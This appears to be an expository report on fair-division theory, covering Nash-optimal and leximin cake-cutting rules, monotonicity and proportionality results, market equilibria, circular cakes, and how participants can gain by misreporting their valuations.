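A rule with a strictly concave $w$ can still be unfair. For example, with $w(v)=\sqrt v$ on the original cake, the sum $\sqrt a+\sqrt{1-0.8a}$ is largest when Alice gets about 69% of the left part. Bob then values his share at 0.444, which is less than half of the cake.

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai show that a rule using relative values is proportional if $w$ is what they call hyper-concave, meaning that $x\,w'(x)$ never increases as $x$ grows. A 1% rise in a person's value then adds no more to the sum when that value is high than when it is low. The square root is not hyper-concave, because $x\,w'(x) = \sqrt x/2$ increases with $x$.

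The proof starts from a test that every optimal division must pass. If person $j$ holds a slice $H$, then moving a sliver of it to person $i$ cannot raise the sum, so

$$w'(V_j(X_j))\,V_j(H)\ \ge\ w'(V_i(X_i))\,V_i(H).$$

Suppose that $i$ envies $j$, and let $H$ be the whole of $j$'s share. Then $V_i(X_j)$ is larger than $V_i(X_i)$, and the inequality gives

$$w'(V_j(X_j))\,V_j(X_j)\ >\ w'(V_i(X_i))\,V_i(X_i).$$

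Since $x\,w'(x)$ never increases, $j$'s relative value must be lower than $i$'s, so people envy only those who are worse off than they are. Suppose someone values their own share at less than $1/n$ of the cake. They then value someone else's share at more than $1/n$, and so envy its owner. That owner must be even worse off, and so envies someone worse off still. With finitely many people, this chain of envy cannot continue forever, so everyone values their own share at $1/n$ or more.

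For the logarithm, $x\,w'(x)$ is always 1. If anyone envied another person, the strict inequality above would become $1 > 1$, which is impossible. The Nash-optimal rule is therefore envy-free as well as proportional.

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai could not say whether hyper-concavity is necessary in general, but the answer is known for power functions. Let $w(v)=v^p/p$ for $p\ne 0$ and $w(v)=\log v$ for $p=0$. *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (2024) proves that the relative rule is proportional for every $p\le 0$, and that for every $p>0$ it fails to be proportional on some cake with two people and two parts. The Alice-and-Bob cake shows the failure. When Bob has exactly half the cake, Alice has 0.625, and giving her more still raises the sum if $0.625\,w'(0.625)$ exceeds $0.5\,w'(0.5)$, which it does for every $p>0$. The paper also shows that the guarantee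 for $p\le 0$ doesn't extend to envy-freeness.

### Why only the logarithm passes every test

Using absolute values gives resource monotonicity and using relative values gives proportionality, so a rule with both properties has to be expressible either way. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms of people's values is the same rule in both versions, because dividing each person's value by their value for the whole cake subtracts a constant from each logarithm and doesn't change which division has the largest sum.

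No other $w$ works, and in the absolute family proportionality alone is enough to show this. Take a uniform cake worth $2a$ to Alice and $2b$ to Bob. A proportional rule must split it equally, which gives them $a$ and $b$. Both receive part of the same uniform cake, so the test for an optimal division holds in both directions, and $a\,w'(a)=b\,w'(b)$. Since $a$ and $b$ were arbitrary, $x\,w'(x)$ is constant, so $w$ must be a logarithm, up to a positive factor and an added constant.

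The relative family takes more work, since many of its members are proportional. The proof shows that resource monotonicity rules out all of them except the logarithm. It first establishes that a proportional and essentially single-valued rule needs a strictly concave $w$. It then uses cakes like this one, where $k$ other people have identical tastes:

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Added slice |
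|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Before the last slice is added, Alice gets slice 2, Bob gets slice 3 and they share slice 1 equally, for a value of 0.75 each. The added slice doubles the value of the whole cake for Bob and for the $k$ others. If $k$ is large, at least one of the others has a much smaller relative value than Bob, and a strictly concave $w$ gives the added slice to such people ahead of him, so Bob gets none of it. Resource monotonicity then requires that neither he nor Alice lose any of slice 1, so they must still share it equally.

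Alice's relative value is still 0.75, but Bob's has fallen to 0.375. Slice 1 is now worth 0.5 to Alice and 0.25 to Bob in relative terms. For an equal split to remain optimal, $0.5\,w'(0.75)$ must equal $0.25\,w'(0.375)$, or equivalently, $0.75\,w'(0.75)=0.375\,w'(0.375)$. Changing the numbers in the example gives the same equation for other pairs of values, so $w$ must again be a logarithm.

The number of other people in this proof has no upper limit. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai leave open which rules are both proportional and resource-monotonic when the group can't exceed a fixed size.

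The theorem also covers only rules that maximise such sums. One rule outside this family gives each of $n$ people a share that everybody values at exactly $1/n$ of the cake. It is proportional, envy-free and monotone in both senses, but wasteful. On the original cake, it gives Alice and Bob 0.5 each, whereas the Nash-optimal rule gives Alice 0.625 without leaving Bob worse off.

Two later results single out the same rule under weaker assumptions. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) studies rules for indivisible goods that maximize any continuous, strictly increasing function of people's values, not only a sum. A rule is proportional up to $k$ goods if each person would reach a proportional share after receiving at most $k$ more goods. For every fixed $k$, only the Nash-optimal rule guarantees this in problems where everyone can get something of value.

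A key step in their proof also works for a uniform cake. If the rule must split such a cake equally, then raising one person's value by a small percentage and lowering another's by the same percentage can never increase overall welfare, since both outcomes come from dividing the same cake. Repeating many tiny steps multiplies one value by $T$ and divides the other by $T$. The steps can also run in reverse, so welfare must be the same before and after, and can therefore depend only on the product of people's values. For absolute values, this extends the uniqueness result from sums to any continuous and strictly increasing measure of welfare.

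*Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) studies a finite number of uniform divisible goods, which amounts to a cake with uniform parts. Its main condition, a weak form of Maskin monotonicity, is that if someone receives none of a good and comes to value it less, the old division remains acceptable. Only the Nash-optimal rule satisfies this condition together with efficiency, single-valuedness and equal treatment of people with the same tastes. This result doesn't assume that the rule maximises anything.

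### What the utilitarian and leximin rules lose

The main alternatives either maximize the sum of values or give priority to the worst-off person. Leximin rules do the latter by making the smallest value as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. They too have absolute and relative versions. The table shows Alice's and Bob's values before and after the cake gains the part that Alice likes.

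| Rule | Original cake (Alice, Bob) | Larger cake (Alice, Bob) | Properties the rule lacks in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-optimal | 0.625, 0.5 | 0.875, 0.7 | None of those below |
| Absolute utilitarian | 1, 0.2 | 1.5, 0.2 | Proportionality, envy-freeness, single-valuedness |
| Relative utilitarian | 1, 0.2 | 0.5, 1 | The same three, and resource monotonicity |
| Absolute leximin | 0.556, 0.556 | 0.778, 0.778 | Proportionality, envy-freeness |
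| Relative leximin | 0.556, 0.556 | 0.955, 0.636 | Resource monotonicity, envy-freeness |

All five rules are Pareto efficient and population-monotonic.

The absolute utilitarian rule gives every slice to whoever values it most. Adding cake therefore doesn't change how the original cake is divided, so the rule is resource-monotonic. However, Bob gets only a fifth of the original cake by his own valuation. The rule is not single-valued because it can split a slice in any way between people who value it equally.

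Under the relative version, adding a new part can change how the old land is divided. Adding land that only Alice wants raises her total value from 1 to 1.5, so her relative value for the left part falls to two-thirds, below Bob's 0.8. Bob then gets the whole left part, and Alice's absolute value drops from 1 to 0.5.

The absolute leximin rule avoids this problem. Suppose that when the cake grows, a slice of Ann's old share goes to Bob. Ann was no better off than Bob before, or the rule would already have given him some of that slice. She is no worse off than Bob afterwards, or the rule would give some of it back. So if Ann has lost, Bob has lost too. Anything the losers gave up therefore went to other losers, and they could all return to their old shares without hurting anyone else. That would make the new division inefficient, which the leximin rule does not allow.

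The rule's weakness is that it depends on the units used to express people's values. If the left part were worth 10 to Alice instead of 1, the rule would give her just over 9% of the original cake to keep her absolute value equal to Bob's.

Relative leximin repairs this, and it is always proportional. According to Bogomolnaia and colleagues, it is also resource-monotonic for two people, which is why the table shows no loss. They use three people to show how it fails:

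| | Good a | Good b | Good c | Added good d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Carl | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

At first each person gets their favourite good, which is worth three-fifths of the total to them. The Nash-optimal rule splits the new good between Bob and Carl, which raises each one's absolute value from 3 to 5. But their totals have grown from 5 to 9, so their relative values have fallen to five-ninths, below Alice's three-fifths. Relative leximin compensates them by also taking about 7% of good a from Alice. Her value drops from 3 to about 2.8, even though Bob and Carl each already have more absolute value than she does.

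### The Nash-optimal rule as a market

The Nash-optimal rule can also be described as a market in which everyone has the same budget, which economists call competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Each person gets one unit of play money, and every part of the cake has a price. The prices are in equilibrium if everyone buys the best share they can afford and these shares make up the whole cake without overlapping.

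The right price for each slice is its owner's value for it divided by the owner's value for their entire share. Everyone's share then costs 1. On the original cake, the left part costs $1/0.625=1.6$ using Alice's values, which matches $0.8/0.5$ using Bob's. The right part costs $0.2/0.5=0.4$. Alice spends all her money on 62.5% of the left part. Bob spends 0.6 on the rest of it and 0.4 on the right part.

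These are equilibrium prices because of the optimality test from the proportionality proof. With $w=\ln$, the test implies that no slice is worth more to person $i$ than its price multiplied by $V_i(X_i)$, so nobody can get more value per unit of money than they already get from their own share. The equilibrium is strong, meaning that each person buys only slices that offer them the best ratio of value to price. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai also prove the converse, that every strong equilibrium is Nash-optimal.

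A second proof of resource monotonicity uses market prices. When the cake grows, prices on the old cake never rise, so everyone can still afford their old share and nobody ends up with less value. In the example, the price of the left part falls from 1.6 to about 1.14, and the price of the right part falls from 0.4 to about 0.29.

To see why prices can't rise, suppose that some region of the old cake became more expensive while the rest did not. Anyone who buys part of that region at the new prices must have found it an even better bargain at the old prices, and so must have spent their whole budget there. If there are $k$ such people, each with a budget of 1, the region used to cost at least $k$. These people are now the only owners of the region, so it costs at most $k$, which contradicts the assumption that it became more expensive.

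For uniform parts, Bogomolnaia and colleagues give another proof in which the cake grows gradually. As long as Alice and Bob share the left part, the optimality test fixes the ratio of their values at 1 to 0.8, so whenever Alice gains, Bob gains too.

Weaker definitions of the equilibrium lose some of these properties. Dietrich Weller, who brought the idea into cake-cutting in 1985, required only that nobody could afford a better piece of the existing cake. Every such equilibrium is envy-free, since everyone has the same budget and could have bought anyone else's share. But it can be wasteful. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai give this example:

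| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Price | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

Alice buys the first two slices and Bob buys the third. One of Alice's slices is worthless to her, but she doesn't mind spending 0.8 on it because she already has everything she wants. Bob would like that slice but has no money left.

A stricter version requires people to choose the cheapest among equally good pieces. This restores efficiency but still doesn't determine who gets what. On the larger version of Alice and Bob's cake, set the prices at 1.6 for the left part, 0.2 for the right part and 0.2 for the added part. Alice buys the added part and half of the left, and Bob buys the rest. Neither can afford a piece of this cake that they value more. Alice gets a value of 1 and Bob gets 0.6. The Nash-optimal division also meets the stricter requirement, but it gives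 them 0.875 and 0.7.

In the first of these, Alice gets four times as much value for her money from the added part as from the left part, and she would buy more of the added part if there were more. The strong definition rules this out by comparing ratios of value to price, even when a person has already bought all of the better bargain. Ordinary markets for uniform goods don't need the extra condition, because their standard definition lets a buyer consider buying more than the total supply.

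The market description also helps with computation. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai knew of an exact method only for densities that are flat on each of finitely many slices. Gao and Kroer (2020), in *Infinite-Dimensional Fisher Markets and Tractable Fair Division*, extended it to densities made of straight, possibly sloping segments, with a method that runs in polynomial time. The problem is difficult because the right cuts depend on the equilibrium prices, so the method can't fix them in advance.

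Equilibrium prices still depend on what people report. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (2023) uses a version of the rule's resource monotonicity to study misreporting.

### Complements, chores and indivisible goods

The throw-away paradox also arises in a market, but it doesn't contradict these results. Its two goods complement each other, so having more of one makes the other more valuable, whereas the values of separate pieces of cake add up. Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that when people may want goods in fixed proportions, no efficient single-valued rule can be resource-monotonic and also guarantee everyone at least the value of an equal split.

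If the cake consists of chores, an efficient rule that guarantees everyone at least as good an outcome as an equal split can't be monotone, even when values are additive. Suppose chore a has a disutility of 1 for Alice and 4 for Bob, while chore b has a disutility of 4 for Alice and 1 for Bob. An efficient rule must leave at least one of them with a disutility of 1 or less, because each could do the chore they find easy. Suppose that person is Alice. If chore a shrinks to a ninth of its size, an equal split would give Bob a disutility of $(4/9+1)/2=13/18$, so the rule can't make him do more than 13/18 of chore b. Alice has to do at least the remaining 5/18, which gives her a disutility of at least 10/9, so she is worse off even though there is less work to do. If Bob is the one who starts with a disutility of 1 or less, shrinking chore b has the same effect on him.

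Bogomolnaia and colleagues use this example to prove that no efficient single-valued rule for chores combines resource monotonicity with the equal-split guarantee. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (2017) finds that the competitive rule remains resource-monotonic for mixtures of goods and chores if the goods outweigh the chores.

The Nash-optimal rule also loses resource monotonicity when the goods can't be cut. Suppose a painting is worth 4 to both Alice and Bob, and a clock is worth 2 to Bob and nothing to Alice. The rule gives Alice the painting and Bob the clock, since this yields the largest product of their values, $4\times 2=8$. Then they find a ring worth 3 to Alice and nothing to Bob. If Alice gets both the ring and the painting, the product is $7\times 2=14$. If Bob gets the painting, the product is $3\times 6=18$, so the rule gives it to him and Alice's value falls from 4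 to 3. If the painting could be divided, she could have given up only part of it.

Some restrictions on preferences restore monotonicity. *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations* (2023) considers people for whom each extra good adds either one unit of value or nothing, and having more goods never increases the value of adding another. With a fixed way of breaking ties, maximising the sum of any concave function of people's values is resource-monotonic in this setting, as it is for absolute values on a cake.

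## Why does monotonicity clash with efficiency when each person must get one connected piece?

When people may hold separate pieces, the Nash-optimal rule is efficient, envy-free and monotone in both senses. If each person must get a single interval, it isn't even proportional. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai show this with the earlier six-slice cake, which Alice values evenly and Bob values most in the middle. The only proportional cut gives them 6 each, for a product of 36. Moving the cut three-quarters of a slice to give Bob nearly all of the middle changes the values to 4.5 and 9 and raises the product to 40.5, so the rule leaves Alice with less than half of the cake.

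Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that when each person must get one connected piece, a rule that is both proportional and Pareto efficient can be neither resource monotone nor population monotone.

### Two cakes that rule out monotonicity

The proof for resource monotonicity needs only two people:

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Added slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
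| Bob | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Before the cake grows, Alice and Bob each value it at 8, so a proportional rule must give each of them at least 4. Alice can't reach 4 without part of slice 1. Her piece must be on the left, because otherwise Bob would get only the rest of slice 1, which is worthless to him. Slice 2 is worth nothing to her and 4 to Bob, and extending her piece into slice 3 would leave Bob with less than 4. A proportional and efficient rule must therefore give Alice slice 1 and Bob the rest, for values of 6 and 8.

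The larger cake is worth 14 to Alice, so she now needs 7. If she took her piece from the left, she would need the first three slices, leaving Bob with only 2. She must instead take the right end, including all of slice 4. Bob then gets at most the first three slices, worth 6 to him, so he loses at least 2 because the cake has grown. If pieces didn't have to be connected, Alice could take both end slices and Bob could keep everything he had.

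The proof for population monotonicity uses three people:

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Slice 5 | Slice 6 | Slice 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Carl | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Everyone values the whole cake at 7, so each person needs at least 7/3. Bob wants only slice 6, and an efficient rule gives him exactly that slice. If Carl's piece were to the left of Bob's, Carl could reach 7/3 only by taking parts of slices 2 and 4 and all of slice 3 between them. Alice would then have at most 2, which is too little. So Carl gets slice 7, worth 3, and Alice gets the first five slices, worth 7.

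Suppose Bob leaves. Alice and Carl each need 3.5. Carl still can't be on the left, because he would again need all of slice 3. His piece must run from the right end of the cake into slice 4, so Alice keeps at most the first three slices, worth 5. She is worse off even though she is sharing with one fewer person.

When Bob is present, no division of the same cake is both envy-free and efficient. Such a division would be proportional, so it would have to be the one above, but there Carl would envy Alice because he values slices 2 and 4 at 4 in total. A market with equal budgets can't have an efficient equilibrium here either, since that equilibrium would be envy-free.

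### Where the exchange argument fails

When people can hold separate pieces, Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove monotonicity by having someone who gained return a slice to someone who lost. The three-person cake shows why this doesn't work for intervals. After Bob leaves, Carl holds slice 5, which is worth 2 to Alice and nothing to him. If separate pieces were allowed, he could return it without losing any value and bring Alice back to 7. But Carl also holds slice 4, which lies between slice 5 and Alice's piece, so she couldn't add slice 5 to her interval. Giving up slice 5 would also split Carl's interval and lower his value from 5 to 3.

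In the two-person example, once the cake has grown, Alice could return slice 4 to Bob because his piece is next to it. Their values would go back to 6 and 8, so neither would have lost anything, but the division would be unfair because Alice would have only 6 of the 14 that the whole cake is now worth to her.

Both counterexamples depend on slices that are worthless to somebody. Efficiency stops the rule from giving Alice slice 2 of the first cake because she values it at exactly zero. If she valued it even slightly, the rule could give it to her, leaving Bob with 4 at first and room to gain later. Barbanel, Brams and Stromquist (2009), in *Cutting a Pie Is Not a Piece of Cake*, note that weak and full Pareto efficiency coincide for connected pieces too if nobody values at zero a stretch that somebody else values, because shifting the boundaries can spread one person's gain to everyone. A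 rule that is only weakly efficient in general is therefore fully efficient on these cakes, and the two impossibility theorems no longer hold in general for them.

### Giving everyone the same value

The relative-equitable rule gives everyone the same relative value and makes that value as large as possible. To find such a division, the people take a fixed order from left to right, and each places a knife at the left end of the cake. As a number rises from zero, each person moves their knife so that the stretch between it and the previous knife always has that relative value to them. If a knife reaches a stretch that its holder values at zero, the number pauses while the knife crosses it, and the people further right move their knives to keep their own values constant. When the last knife reaches the right end, all the pieces have the same relative value. Each order gives one common value,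 and the rule uses an order that gives the highest.

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai derive most of the rule's properties from one fact. If some division gives everyone at least $v$, then so does the equal-value division with the people in the same order. Suppose the equal-value division gave everyone less than $v$. The leftmost person's piece would have to end earlier than before, and the rightmost person's piece would have to start later. Someone's piece would then start no later and end no earlier than before. That person would still have everything they had before, so their value couldn't have fallen.

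The rule is proportional because a proportional division into intervals always exists, and the equal-value division with people in the same order must also give everyone at least $1/n$. It is weakly efficient because a division that was better for everybody would lead to a higher common value. It is also population monotone. When someone leaves, a neighbour can take their piece, and everyone who remains still has at least the old common value, so the new common value is at least as high.

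The absolute-equitable rule does the same with absolute values. It too is weakly efficient and population monotone, and it is also resource monotone, because new cake can go to the person next to it in the same way as an abandoned piece. This doesn't work for relative values, since new cake can lower the relative value of a piece that hasn't changed. The following cake shows the difference:

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Added slice 5 | Added slice 6 |
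|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

On the original four slices, both rules cut in the middle, and each person gets 20 out of 22. After the cake grows, the relative-equitable rule cuts after slice 3. Alice gets 21 out of 42 and Bob gets 12 out of 24, so Bob loses 8. The absolute-equitable rule raises both to about 20.2, but for Alice this is only 48% of the larger cake's value. Shares under this rule can be much more unequal. If the whole cake is worth 1 to Alice and 100 to Bob, Bob gets at most 1% of its value to him.

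Neither rule is easy to carry out exactly. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai cite a proof by Katarína Cechlárová and Eva Pillárová that no finite sequence of questions can always find a division into intervals that is both proportional and equal in value. Moving-knife procedures avoid this problem because the knives move continuously. Cechlárová and Pillárová also found finite procedures that make the values as close to equal as desired.

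### Repairing cut-and-choose

For two people, a small change to cut-and-choose makes it resource monotone. In the rightmost-mark rule, each person marks the rightmost point that halves the cake's value for them. The rule cuts at the mark further to the right and gives the right-hand piece to the person who made it, who is in effect the cutter. The other person gets the left-hand piece, which contains their own half and usually something extra.

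On the river bank from earlier, where the added land made Bob worse off under ordinary cut-and-choose, the two rules give these values:

| | Bank from 0 to 5 (Alice, Bob) | Bank from 0 to 6 (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose, Alice cuts | 30, 7.5 | 39, 6.2 |
| Rightmost mark | 36.6, 4.4 | 39, 6.2 |

On the shorter bank, Alice's mark is at 3 and Bob's at about 3.49, so Bob takes the right-hand piece and gets only half of the value. The added land moves Alice's mark to about 3.66, past Bob's, so they switch sides and both gain. The new rule avoids the loss by giving Bob less of the shorter bank than cut-and-choose did, not more of the longer one.

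For the general proof, suppose Bob has the rightmost mark and cake is then added on the right. Neither mark can move left. If Bob still has the rightmost mark, he gets half of a cake that is worth at least as much to him as the old one, and Alice's piece extends at least as far as it did. If Alice now has the rightmost mark, Bob gets the left-hand piece and Alice gets the other, which she values equally. The left-hand piece contains Alice's old share, so she is at least as well off as before. Bob is too, because he valued her old share exactly as much as his own.

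The proof requires the cake to grow on the right. If cake that only Bob values were added on the left, his mark would move left and Alice's piece could shrink. A rule for that case would have to use the leftmost mark.

If both densities are positive everywhere, Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that this is the only rule for two people that is proportional, weakly efficient and resource monotone. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (2019) cites this result and calls the rule "rightmost leaves". The cake with values of 10 and 1 illustrates the proof. Bob's mark on the original four slices is at 2.9. Suppose the cake gains a slice worth 19.8 to Alice and a tiny amount $d$ to Bob. Alice's mark moves to 2.9, and Bob's moves slightly beyond it. Any proportional rule must now cut at 2.9 or later and give Bob the right-hand piece, which is worth at most $11+d$ to him. A resource-monotone rule can't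 have given him more than that before the slice was added. Since $d$ can be as small as we like, Bob must have had exactly 11, half the original cake's value to him.

Achieving monotonicity this way can leave one person much worse off. The rule gives Alice 20.9 and Bob 11 on the original four slices, while a cut in the middle would give them 20 each. Both divisions are efficient, because moving the cut to the middle would leave Alice with 0.9 less.

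### Which combinations are possible

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai also describe an exactly proportional rule, mainly as a benchmark. It gives each person an interval they value at exactly $1/n$ of the cake and discards the rest. This makes it monotone in both senses but very wasteful. If Alice wants only the left half of a cake and Bob wants only the right half, each gets half of what they want and nobody gets the rest.

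| Rule | Number of people | Proportional | Weakly efficient | Resource monotone | Population monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly proportional | Any | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative-equitable | Any | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Absolute-equitable | Any | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rightmost-mark | Two | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for two people |
| Cut-and-choose | Two | Yes | Yes | No | Only for two people |

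Only rightmost-mark and cut-and-choose are envy-free, and none of the five is Pareto efficient on every cake. The classic protocols for larger groups are not even weakly efficient. Suppose six slices are worth 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 to Alice, and 2, 3, 1, 1, 5 and 0 to both Bob and Carl. The Banach–Knaster, Dubins–Spanier and Even–Paz protocols all give Alice the first slice, worth 2, and leave Bob and Carl with 5 each. If Alice took the last slice instead, she would get 4, and the other two could have 6 each.

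Segal-Halevi and Sziklai leave open whether any rule for three or more people is proportional, weakly efficient and resource monotone. They also don't know of a rule that has all four properties in the table for groups of varying size, and they don't know how to combine envy-freeness with monotonicity for three or more people. These questions still appear to be unanswered.

### When the cake is a circle

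Some goods have no ends, such as the road around a lake or a 24-hour rota. Thomson (2006), in *Children crying at birthday parties. Why?*, studies how to divide a circle into arcs, one for each person. He allows any continuous preferences under which people prefer an arc to any shorter arc inside it, so their values need not come from a density. *Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2012) points out that a circle differs from an interval only because each person must get one piece. If people could hold several pieces, we could cut the circle at one point and treat it as an interval, and an arc that crossed that point would count as two intervals.

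Envy-free divisions of a circle always exist, because we can cut the circle open at any point and use an envy-free division of the resulting interval. But these divisions can be inefficient even when everyone values every part. Suppose Alice gets 3/4 of her value from the north half of the circle, Bob gets 3/4 of his from the south half, and both value the east and west halves equally. If one takes the east half and the other takes the west, each gets 1/2 and nobody is envious. But each would get 3/4 if Alice took the north half and Bob took the south.

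On an interval where everyone values every part, an envy-free division into connected pieces is always efficient among such divisions. Barbanel and colleagues credit the proof to David Gale. If a new division uses different cuts, at least one of its pieces lies strictly inside an old piece. Whoever gets that smaller piece valued their old share at least as much as the larger piece, so they are now worse off. On a circle, all the cuts can rotate together, so no new piece has to lie inside an old one.

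Thomson shows that, under his broad class of preferences, even two people may have no division that is both envy-free and efficient. In his example, the efficient divisions form two separate groups. Alice envies Bob throughout one group, and Bob envies Alice throughout the other. Two divisions can also be equally good for everyone even though only one of them is envy-free.

This problem does not arise for two people if at least one of them, say Alice, has additive values. Alice does not envy Bob if her piece has at least half of the total value to her. Of all the divisions that give her exactly half, the one Bob likes best is both envy-free and efficient. Barbanel and colleagues find it with a procedure in which Alice rotates two knives around the circle, keeping the two arcs equal in value to her, and Bob then takes the best arc he has seen.

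Thomson left open what happens when three people have additive values. Barbanel and colleagues later proved that for any group of three or more people, some densities that are positive everywhere allow no division that is both envy-free and efficient. Their densities are almost uniform, with small differences that force people into a fixed order around the circle. If all the arcs are equally long, nobody is envious, but rotating them by half an arc's length would make person 1 slightly better off and nobody worse off. But after the rotation, each of the others sees a small bonus in the next person's arc and needs a slightly longer arc to avoid envy. Person 1 ends up with the shortest arc and loses more than the rotation gained. The conflict in this example is tiny, since for three people each bonus is worth about 1/6,561 of an average arc. Barbanel and colleagues don't know whether the conflict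 can be much larger.

Thomson gets better results with another test of fairness, egalitarian-equivalence. A division is egalitarian-equivalent if everyone finds their own arc exactly as good as the same reference arc. The possible reference arcs could be, for example, all those that start at the northernmost point and run clockwise, from an empty arc to the whole circle. Each person's share is as good to them as one of these arcs. The rule chooses a division in which this reference arc is the same for everyone and as long as possible. Such a division always exists and is efficient. For two people, every envy-free division is egalitarian-equivalent, but an egalitarian-equivalent division may leave someone envious.

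These rules also satisfy preference-replacement solidarity and population monotonicity. If Alice's preferences change, the common reference arc may lengthen or shorten. Everyone else still ranks the reference arcs as before, so they all gain or lose together. If the reference arc became longer when a newcomer joined, the original group could have done better beforehand by giving the newcomer's arc to a neighbour, which contradicts the rule's choice. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem for intervals, because Thomson's preferences allow no worthless stretches and egalitarian-equivalence doesn't guarantee anyone a proportional share.

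He doesn't apply resource monotonicity to a circle, because enlarging a circle means cutting it open and inserting a new stretch, after which some of the old arcs no longer exist. Instead, he suggests requiring only that everyone gain or lose together.

Efficiency and strategy-proofness are much harder to combine. Thomson proves that for two people, the only rules with both properties are dictatorial, meaning that the same person always gets the whole circle. His proof starts with a circle whose north and south halves are each uniform. Each person reports how much a metre in the south is worth compared with a metre in the north. If Alice reports a higher number than Bob, every efficient division gives her an arc that lies inside the south half or contains all of it. Both people rank these divisions only by the length of her arc. If that length depended on the exact numbers, one of them could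 gain by changing their report, so it must be the same whenever Alice's number is higher. It must also be fixed, possibly at a different length, whenever her number is lower.

If the two true numbers are equal, either person can make Alice's number the higher or the lower one by lying slightly. For neither to gain, Alice's arc must be worth the same in both cases. But a 1-kilometre arc in the south and one in the north are worth the same only if the number is exactly 1. For Alice's two arcs to be equally good whatever the number is, she must get nothing in both cases or the whole circle in both. Whoever gets the whole circle is also a dictator under all other preferences, because they could always report one of these simple ones and get everything.

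With two people, Thomson's egalitarian-equivalent rules therefore can't be strategy-proof, even though they satisfy both solidarity and population monotonicity. If people already own arcs, no efficient and strategy-proof rule can guarantee everyone something at least as good as what they started with.

Giving up efficiency makes other truthful rules possible. For instance, Alice could choose from a fixed list of arcs and Bob could get the rest of the circle. With three people, an efficient and strategy-proof rule need not be dictatorial, but Thomson's example is unfair. Alice always gets nothing, and her report about which half of the circle she prefers determines whether Bob or Carl gets everything. Thomson leaves open which efficient and strategy-proof rules remain for larger groups if nobody may change another person's share without changing their own.

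## Does a monotone rule stop people from misreporting?

Like Thomson's rules for the circle, the Nash-optimal rule is monotone but not strategy-proof. Resource and population monotonicity deter only manipulation that changes the cake or the group sharing it. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai do not analyze false valuations, and their proofs assume that everyone's valuation is known.

### What resource and population monotonicity deter

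Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, point out that if a rule isn't resource monotone, someone may have a reason to destroy goods or hide a discovery. In the river-bank example, Bob's share under cut-and-choose fell from 7.5 to 6.2 when the bank grew. If Bob alone had known about the new land, he would have done better not to mention it. Under a resource-monotone rule, he would gain nothing by staying silent.

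This assumes that he leaves the hidden land unused. Suppose Alice and Bob are due to split 2 hectares of uniform land equally, and Alice hides 1 hectare and farms it herself. She ends up with 1.5 hectares instead of 1, even though equal division is resource monotone.

Population monotonicity removes the gain from bringing in another claimant, such as the 10 that Carl gained from Bob's presence in the moving-knife example. This holds only if the newcomer is a real person who keeps their own share. If Alice and Bob split a field equally and Alice registers an imaginary cousin, she collects two-thirds of the field instead of half. Population monotonicity also doesn't stop people from pushing others out, since those who remain may gain when someone leaves.

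People have more opportunities to manipulate a rule when they bring their own goods to the division. *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation* (Thomson, 2012) describes four. Someone may withdraw with their goods, or give the goods to another participant before withdrawing. They may invite an outsider and lend that person some goods to take part with. They may also trade privately with someone beforehand, on the terms the rule would have set for that person.

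In all these cases, everyone's valuation stays the same while the cake or the list of participants changes. Misreporting changes only the valuation a participant reports, so neither condition restricts it.

### Exaggerating on the two-part cake

The two-part cake from earlier is enough to show a profitable lie. The calculation is this report's own illustration, not a published example. Alice values only the left part, at 1, and Bob values the left part at 0.8 and the right part at 0.2.

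Suppose Bob reports $b$ for the left part and $1-b$ for the right. If Alice gets a fraction $a$ of the left part, Bob's share appears to be worth $1-ba$, so the rule maximises $a(1-ba)$. When $b$ is at least 1/2, the maximum is at

$$a=\frac{1}{2b}.$$

Bob gets the rest of the left part and all of the right part. By his true valuation, this is worth

$$0.8\left(1-\frac{1}{2b}\right)+0.2=1-\frac{0.4}{b}.$$

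| Bob's report for the left part | Alice's fraction of the left part | Bob's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.4% | 0.429 |
| 0.8 (the truth) | 62.5% | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 55.6% | 0.556 |
| 0.99 | 50.5% | 0.596 |

Bob gains about 19% by reporting 0.99. He can get as close as he likes to 0.6, but he shouldn't report exactly 1, because the right part would then appear worthless to both of them and the rule could give it to Alice.

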